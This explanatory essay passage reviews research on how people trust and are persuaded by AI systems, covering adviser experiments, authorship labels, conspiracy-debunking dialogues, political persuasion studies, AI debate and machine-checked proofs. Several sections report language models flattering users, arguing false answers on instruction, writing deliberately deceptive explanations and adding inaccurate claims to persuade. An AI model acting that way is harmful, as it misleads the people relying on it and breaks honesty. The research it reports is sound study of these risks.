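Jones and colleagues tested in four experiments whether people use that kind of track record. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. They got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in an online chat, usually for about a minute, and could change their answers.

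In the first four conversations, the researchers had the adviser defend the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some groups learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback.

The fifth question differed between experiments. In Experiments 1 and 2, the participant felt unsure about it, and the adviser was right about half the time. In Experiment 3, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the adviser was always wrong. In Experiment 4, participants were about 90% confident, and the adviser was again right about half the time. The table shows how many people held the adviser's answer at the end of the fifth conversation.

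| Experiment and adviser | Always right before | Right half the time before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5, feedback (123 people) | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5, no feedback (128 people) | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: bare answer, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: bare answer, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |
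| 4: GPT-5, feedback (140 people) | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another participant, feedback (123 people) | 51% | 45% | – |

Experiment 3 had 420 participants, with 39 to 61 in each group. Its results are the clearest because the researchers randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. With feedback, 67% followed an adviser that had always been right and 21% followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So people used the adviser's track record when feedback let them see it.

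The 67% may look like gullibility, since those people gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. But the feedback had also taught them something about themselves. The researchers had chosen the first four questions so that each participant had confidently got two right and two wrong. By the fifth conversation, a participant in this group had seen the adviser be right four times out of four and their own confident answers be right only twice. On that evidence, it was sensible to follow the adviser. (Their confidence was a poor guide in general, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.)

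It is harder to defend the 61% of participants in Experiment 1 who followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times. Participants were so unsure of these answers that we would expect about 40% to switch by chance, but 61% is clearly higher. When a question has only two answers, an adviser who is always wrong is very useful, because a person can choose the other answer.

Participants in Experiment 1 weren't told that the adviser was a language model. The instructions mentioned only "an advisor" who might not always be correct. Many probably guessed, because in Experiment 4, where the instructions were equally vague, 94% of those who had talked to GPT-5 identified it as an AI system. But Experiment 1 measured how people respond to what a language model writes, and didn't measure how much knowing that it was AI influenced them.

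Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it when they see mistakes, rather than gaining it as the model proves itself. The high starting point is clear from Experiment 4, where 83% of people whose initial answer conflicted with GPT-5's adopted its answer in their first conversation. But the claim that people don't gain trust seems too strong. In Experiment 3, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 67% of people who got feedback and 38% of those who didn't, so seeing it succeed apparently raised trust too.

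Users rarely get feedback this clear. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice about a diet or a career may wait years for the result, and many other things will also affect it. The experiments probably exaggerate the problem in one respect, because participants earned nothing for being right and so may have had little reason to resist. People would presumably take more care over an expensive decision, such as whether to have their house underpinned.

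### An answer without reasons

The chat experiments mix argument with trust in the source, because the adviser gave reasons. In the bare-answer version of Experiment 3, participants saw only the words "The LLM Assistant says", followed by an answer, so the source was their only basis for accepting it. Overall, 17% adopted the bare answer, compared with 42% after a conversation.

Given how confident participants were, only about 3% would have been expected to switch by chance, but 17% did. Some people therefore gave up an answer they felt sure of just because an unfamiliar AI system contradicted it. But most of the adviser's influence in conversation came from something other than its bare assertion.

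The track record also raised people's willingness to follow bare answers, from 6% to 25%. The odds rose roughly fivefold, compared with nearly eightfold in conversation, but the experiment couldn't reliably distinguish the two increases. Jones and colleagues think people may have learned whether the adviser's answer was a good clue without forming anything like a relationship with the adviser.

The conversations may have added better arguments, more detail or a friendlier tone. The researchers looked for patterns in what advisers wrote and found that people were more likely to change their minds when the model had flattered them in its first message. They didn't assign flattery at random, so they can't say it caused the change. But the finding fits Kubsch's worry that people respond to features of an answer unrelated to whether it is true.

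### Comparing AI with human advisers

Psychologists compared people's trust in machines and in other people well before chatbots. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm had done better. This became known as algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues (2019) found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, with people giving more weight to numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. In both cases the advice was a forecast or an estimate, and people couldn't question it.

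In Experiment 4, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with a human adviser in 65%. These figures include conversations in which the two agreed from the start. Among participants who disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% and human advisers persuaded 50%.

The design doesn't support reading this as algorithm appreciation, because participants didn't know which kind of adviser they had. Of those who talked to a person, 53% thought it was an AI system, and they were about as likely to change their minds as those who didn't. The human advisers were also ordinary participants, and the researchers had told them which side to take, often on questions they had got wrong themselves. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest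 was less than a mile tall. The result might have been different with physicists as the human advisers.

The track record made much more difference for GPT-5 (90% against 55%) than for the human advisers (51% against 45%). People may expect a machine to perform more consistently than a person, in which case they would learn more about it from four correct answers. Or the human advisers may have explained their correct answers so badly that people gave them little credit. The drop to 55% when GPT-5 had been wrong half the time resembles algorithm aversion, since its mistakes seemed to make people much less willing to follow it. But they still followed it at least as often as they followed a human adviser who had never been wrong.

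### True and false advice

If people could tell true answers from false ones by discussing them, they would depend less on knowing the adviser's record. Jones and colleagues tested for this ability in conversations where the adviser's record couldn't explain why true answers might persuade people more often than false ones. Across all four experiments, a language model that disagreed with a participant persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong.

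The advantage of being right increased with the participant's confidence, from an estimated 1 percentage point at 50% confidence to 17 points at 90%. Most of it came from participants who already had the right answer, who were harder to mislead the more confident they were. This makes sense if people detect a false argument by comparing it with what they know, since a person who is unsure usually knows less that could conflict with it.

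Some false answers also seem hard to defend. For example, a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day is half its day-10 size on day 9. When the researchers told a model to argue that the answer was day 5, it gave up 54% of the time.

When the model gave only its answer, it was no more persuasive when right than when wrong. In the first four rounds of Experiment 3, without feedback, bare answers persuaded 25% of people who disagreed with the model when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. When it gave an argument, it persuaded 81% and 48%. People could check an argument, but they could judge a bare answer only by how plausible it first seemed, and the researchers had chosen questions that people often got wrong.

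But people who resisted false arguments didn't come to distrust the adviser. Without feedback, participants in Experiment 3 rejected many of the consistently wrong adviser's answers in the first four conversations. In the fifth, they followed its advice about as readily as others followed the consistently right adviser's. In the models of testimony, a hearer who finds a claim implausible should lower their trust in its source. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

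People who rated themselves as more expert in physics or logic were no harder to persuade, but people who enjoy thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

### What people report and what they do

People's opinions of an adviser often didn't match how they responded to it. After Experiment 1, participants rated the reliability of the adviser that had never been right at 2.5 out of 7 on average, although 61% of them had just adopted its last answer. In Experiment 2, which gave no feedback, participants correctly thought that the adviser that had always been right said false things less often than the other two, but they followed all three equally.

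A survey of how much people trust AI may therefore poorly predict how often it changes their minds. The same caution applies to studies of authorship labels, which mostly measure what readers think of a text after being told who wrote it.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2026) gave about 1,600 Americans messages about public policy written by a language model and measured how their opinions changed. Some participants were told that an AI system had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages shifted opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no detectable effect on how far opinions shifted.

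Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 Americans to rate, from 1 to 5, how logical 32 comments on news stories were. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it was traditional. Each participant saw one authorship label throughout, although people had written all the comments with help from AI.

| Label on the comments | Average rating of fallacious comments |
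|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Readers treated AI-labelled comments much like unlabelled ones, but human labels made them more lenient. The two groups that saw human labels also finished about three minutes sooner on average, which may mean they checked the reasoning less carefully. When Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to three language models, the labels hardly affected the models' ratings.

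These results conflict less than they seem to. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, labels made little difference to comments without fallacies, and the policy messages used by Gallegos and colleagues were presumably reasonable. A label may matter mainly when the argument is bad. But an effect of almost one point on a five-point scale is large for a few words above a comment, and other studies of AI labels have had mixed results. Participants in this experiment also didn't have to decide whether to change their own views.

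### Turning to AI out of distrust of people

People may also turn to a chatbot because they distrust the alternatives. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) calls this "deferred trust". In the study, 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia said whom they would consult in 30 situations, choosing from an AI system such as ChatGPT, a voice assistant, someone their own age, an adult and a priest.

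Students chose an adult 35% of the time and an AI system 28%. They mostly preferred AI for questions of fact, such as the year the light bulb was invented, and people for social and moral questions. Students who had said they trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose AI.

The design could have produced that last result by itself. Students had to pick one of five advisers, three of them human, so anyone who avoided people had to choose a machine. To show that distrust of people increases trust in AI, researchers would at least have to let participants choose no adviser. The students also said only which adviser they would ask and received no answers, so the study can't show whether they would have believed a surprising one.

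Still, the idea is plausible. For example, Marsh's firm would profit from underpinning the house, so the homeowner may prefer to ask a chatbot that has nothing to gain from the work. Her suspicion is a good reason to discount what Marsh says, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot understands foundations.

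## AI systems as makers of arguments

A chatbot usually gives reasons with its answer, so the homeowner could try to judge what it wrote about clay and foundations instead of deciding how far to trust it. If the reasons are good and she can tell, it doesn't matter that a machine wrote them. But language models can write persuasive reasons for false conclusions as well as true ones, so being persuaded doesn't show that she judged the reasons well.

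### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that an AI system's arguments can change firmly held beliefs comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In two experiments, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, such as fraud in the 2020 presidential election, and gave their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which took about eight minutes. The researchers had instructed the model to argue against the theory and answer each person's evidence. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

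Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of the people who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief had not noticeably recovered ten days or two months later. The dialogue had a smaller effect, about 6 points, on people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world.

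In 2026 *Science*, the journal that had published the paper, issued an expression of concern. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and that an error in the code that merged the data had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers corrected the data in September 2026. The new archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and the average fall in belief is still about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The exact figures above come from the original analysis, but the finding seems secure.

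It is less clear how much these results show about conspiracy believers. Many psychologists think that people adopt conspiracy theories to satisfy needs, such as a wish for certainty or control, and would therefore ignore evidence against them. Costello and colleagues think their results count against this view. The psychologist Robbie Sutton disagrees in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, because he thinks the needs remain even when the belief weakens. Most participants did still lean towards their theory afterwards, but if they had been determined to believe it regardless of the evidence, their belief should hardly have weakened.

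### What changed the believers' minds

The dialogues combined evidence, a patient tone, a machine that might seem neutral, and a chance to raise objections. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed features like these one at a time in two further experiments with 2,193 people, reported in *Just the Facts*.

| What participants received | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
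| The standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| A warning that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| A dialogue presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| A model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| A model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| The standard dialogue | 14.6 |
| One message answering their reasons, with no dialogue | 11.8 |
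| A dialogue about something unrelated | 1.4 |

Only removing the evidence and reasoning made a clear difference. The model's replies in that version still described the theory as false, but they relied on stories, analogies and appeals to emotion. They contained fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, so it may have missed smaller effects of the debate framing or the warning.

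People seem to find facts more persuasive when the facts address their own reasons for a belief. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment run in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024. Some Democrats thought the attempt was staged, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. People who discussed their theory with a language model believed it less afterward than control participants, who either talked about something else or read a fact sheet about the event.

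These experiments show that people responded to evidence, but not that they checked it. In one conversation the model wrote that the Apollo flag had a horizontal rod along the top edge to hold it out. Someone who thinks the flag was waving in a breeze can judge for themselves whether a rod would explain its shape. But unless they look it up, they accept the premise that there was a rod on trust, like the parent who accepted a doctor's report of an outbreak. Removing the facts took away both the argument and the premises that people had accepted on trust, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

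Participants were right to accept most of those premises. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the claims examined from the 2024 dialogues as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false. But a listener who believes whatever an accurate speaker says will also end up with true beliefs. To find out whether people were judging the claims, researchers would have to test how they respond when some claims are false.

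### Whether it mattered that the source was an AI

People may have accepted the facts because they thought of the AI as neutral. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this by telling some of its 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the messages in both cases. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, with no detectable difference between the two groups. However, of those told they were talking to an expert, only 45% later described the expert in a way that showed they thought it was human, and 21% suspected an AI.

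People also usually trust experts, so the experiment shows that people didn't need to think the facts came from a machine, but they might still have rejected the same facts from a source they distrusted. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* provides evidence that distrust would have made them less receptive. In that experiment, ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting common misconceptions about economics when the researchers had led people to see it as politically biased.

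Trust in AI also made some difference in the conspiracy experiments. When Costello and colleagues combined data from three of them, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with about 2 more points of belief change, though people with fairly low trust still changed by 10.7 points. An AI label can even make arguments less persuasive. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, the researchers had expected the label to help, but they concluded that people changed their minds despite knowing they were talking to a machine.

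These studies suggest that people need only moderate trust in a source to accept a premise such as "the Apollo flag had a rod in it." Few people have strong views about how astronauts mounted a flag, so they find this premise far more plausible than the claim that their theory is false.

### Persuading people about politics

Conspiracy theories are an unusually favourable test, because the model generally argues for the truth and has plenty of evidence. On political questions it may argue for either side. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the models which position to support and gave them one of eight sets of instructions.

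Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10.6 points for models told to provide facts and evidence. Some techniques that psychologists recommend, such as appealing to a person's moral values, moved opinions less than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than one point on average. Across the eight strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

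The researchers also trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, they generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive. The method automates what an advocate does when searching through many arguments for one that a particular hearer can't fault.

That search does not favour true replies over false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Participants who heard the most factual claims also heard a larger share of false ones. Instructing a model to provide facts may reduce its accuracy because it can run out of good evidence and continue making claims.

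*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared language models with both ordinary and skilled people in 18,978 online conversations, mostly about British policy questions. Listeners were not told whether their partner was human. The models moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.6 points further than winners of a persuasion tournament, 5.9 further than professional canvassers and 4.6 further than elite debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

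Speed seems to explain most of the gap in persuasion between the models and the human debaters. The models wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also cut the number of factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, so shorter and slower replies may have reduced persuasion in other ways too. But across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very closely.

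Five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. In the earlier study, about 40% of the change from talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. The effect of the conspiracy dialogues, by contrast, hardly changed over two months. Perhaps this is because a person who learns that the flag had a rod seldom hears anyone dispute it, whereas people hear new arguments about taxes or immigration all the time.

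### Why a flood of facts is hard to judge

In the 2026 study, listeners did not appear to filter out false claims. The total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. If listeners had been filtering, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion at least as well as the total. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was linked about as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

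It is easy to see how many small facts can overwhelm a listener. Suppose a woman thinks a policy claim has only a 10% chance of being true. She then hears some separate facts in its favour, and counts each as 1.2 times as likely to be the case if the claim is true as if it is false. That is a small weight, but the weights multiply. After $n$ facts, the odds she should give the claim are

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times 1.2^{\,n}$$

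With 12 facts, about what the slowed-down models provided, she should be 50% sure. With 37, she should be 99% sure.

This is correct if the facts are true, independent and fairly chosen. If the speaker could just as easily have found or invented 37 facts for the opposite conclusion, the listener should stay at 10%. Argument protects people from false conclusions only when they would notice a false premise or a bad inference. A listener who accepts every premise depends on the speaker for that protection, even if she follows each inference perfectly.

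Anyone could look up one of these facts, such as a figure for hospital waiting times. But the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims would arrive at about one every 23 seconds, faster than anyone could look them up. Each claim is also easy to understand, which can make people feel able to judge the whole case. They then feel reassured because the claims can be checked, even though nobody has checked them.

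A listener doesn't have to check every claim. If 11 of the 37 claims were false, a listener who looked up three at random would find a false one about two times in three. Finding one would be a reason to doubt the 34 unchecked claims, which came from the same source. Choosing at random matters, because a speaker who picks the examples can pick true ones. But even if every claim is true, the speaker may have left out facts that support the other side, and looking up the claims won't reveal that.

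Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy the models. Some models in their study were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. They cite another experiment by Costello and colleagues in which language models persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. The same sort of conversation can therefore make people's beliefs more or less accurate, depending on what the model is told to argue.

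### Explanations for right and wrong answers

People who use a chatbot usually ask it a question and read an answer with an explanation, rather than argue with it. A good explanation should help them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) tested this with 308 people who answered questions with help from a language model that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made people rely more on both the model's right answers and its wrong ones.

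Providing sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, and so did inconsistencies in the explanation. Sources give a reader something to check outside the answer. An explanation is inconsistent if, for example, it gives a country's population as 60 million and later uses 40 million. Readers can notice this without knowing the true figure, but they can't rely on it to detect every false explanation, since some may be consistent.

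*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations* (Danry et al., 2025) studied explanations that a model had written to mislead. These explanations strengthened belief in false news headlines, and weakened belief in true ones, more than wrong labels alone did. More reflective people were not reliably protected. But explanations were less convincing when they didn't logically support the label.

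Both studies suggest that people are better at judging whether reasons fit together than whether they are true. Similarly, in the Linda experiments, people stopped accepting an argument once a change to the question meant that the argument no longer supported its conclusion. The puzzle contained everything else they needed to judge the argument. A headline is harder to judge, because a reader can see that an explanation would make it false without knowing whether the explanation is accurate.

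The results seem to conflict with the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which a language model's arguments persuaded people somewhat more often when the arguments were right. But those experiments used many questions about logic and probability, which people can partly work out for themselves. An argument can help people recognize the right answer to such questions and still mislead them when the answer depends entirely on a fact they don't know.

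### Letting two AI systems argue

A listener who can't find the flaw in an argument may recognise it when someone points it out. Researchers have therefore proposed debates in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person who knows less than they do decides between them. The homeowner could have one model argue for underpinning and another against it. She still wouldn't understand foundations, but the models might narrow their disagreement to something she can check, such as whether the crack closes in winter. For this to work, it must be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

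Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debates between two AI models on questions about stories that the models could read but the judges couldn't. After reading a debate, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The models could quote from the story, and software marked the quotations that appeared in it, so judges didn't have to trust either model about the wording. A genuine quotation can still mislead out of context, but an opponent can supply the missing context, which a model arguing alone has no reason to do.

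Debates don't always help. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found no benefit from debates in which people, not AI systems, wrote the arguments. The judges may have needed longer exchanges or more skilful debaters to find the decisive passage.

Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied claims about COVID-19, a subject that divides people outside the laboratory. People judged the claims more accurately after two AI systems had argued opposite sides than after hearing from a single one. Those who already held mainstream views benefited more than sceptics did. We would expect this from the plausibility check, since sceptics find more of the accurate side's premises hard to believe.

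All these experiments used questions with correct answers, but *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective ones. Before the debates, the researchers measured which position each model favoured. Models were more persuasive when they defended the position they already favoured. The researchers take this to support the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The support is indirect, because the position a model favours may be wrong. The researchers also leave open whether the pattern will hold for highly capable systems.

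A debate can also fail when an argument is too long. A model may detect that its opponent's argument contains a mistake but be unable to locate it. The judge must then weigh a detailed argument against a vague objection. Many people would choose the detailed argument, although it is sometimes reasonable to reject an argument one cannot refute.

### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a computer can check for mistakes. Lean is a language for writing proofs so precisely that a program can check every step. For example, Lean would reject the "proof" that 1 = 2 at the step that cancels $a-b$. That step requires a proof that $a-b$ is not zero, and no valid proof exists because $a$ equals $b$.

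When a proof checker accepts a proof, this establishes that the formal conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file. The proof's length hardly matters, because the program applies the same rules to every step. It also doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how persuasively, because the program doesn't respond to style.

The formal statement may still differ from what the author claims. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose somebody writes it in Lean as the statement that for every number $n$, there are primes $p$ and $q$ larger than $n$ that differ by at most 2. This is easy to prove, because $p$ and $q$ can be the same prime, with a difference of 0. Lean would rightly accept the proof, but it would show only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid had already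 proved. To catch this, a mathematician has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof but take knowledge of the subject to check.

Readers also have to know what a proof assumes. Lean can list everything a proof relies on, and readers need to check that list because writers can leave a gap or add an assumption of their own. Finally, readers have to trust the part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs. It is a fairly small program, and other programmers have written separate checkers to compare with it. A mistake in it is possible but much less likely than a mistake in a long proof that only a few people have read. Someone who accepts a theorem because Lean accepted the proof is still relying on trust in a source, but the source is a program with a good track record at one narrow task.

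On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, leaving mathematicians with a lot to check. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean.

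The number of problems matters most for the unchecked results. Suppose the model had solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and had written a convincing but mistaken proof for 2% of the rest. Then 74 of the 374 results that looked correct would be mistaken, or about one in five, even though the model would rarely have made a convincing mistake on any given problem. These figures are invented, and OpenAI did some checking of its own before publishing, but the example shows why a reader shouldn't judge an unchecked proof from such a collection only by how sound it looks.

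Mistakes came to light within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error in an argument they all depended on, and revised 14 others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* says that researchers found errors in some of the papers, but Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which draws on Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI discovered the problems in an internal audit. It also reports that a company representative said about half of the results went out without full verification.

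Independent review had barely begun. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians had not confirmed the major claims and that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings. The early corrections show that the collection contained errors, but because major results usually take months or years to review, they reveal little about how many remain.

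Some of the papers may be hard to review. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. A Lean proof could show him that the result was true, if he had checked the formal statement. He could then use the result in his own work, but he would still have to find out for himself why it was true.
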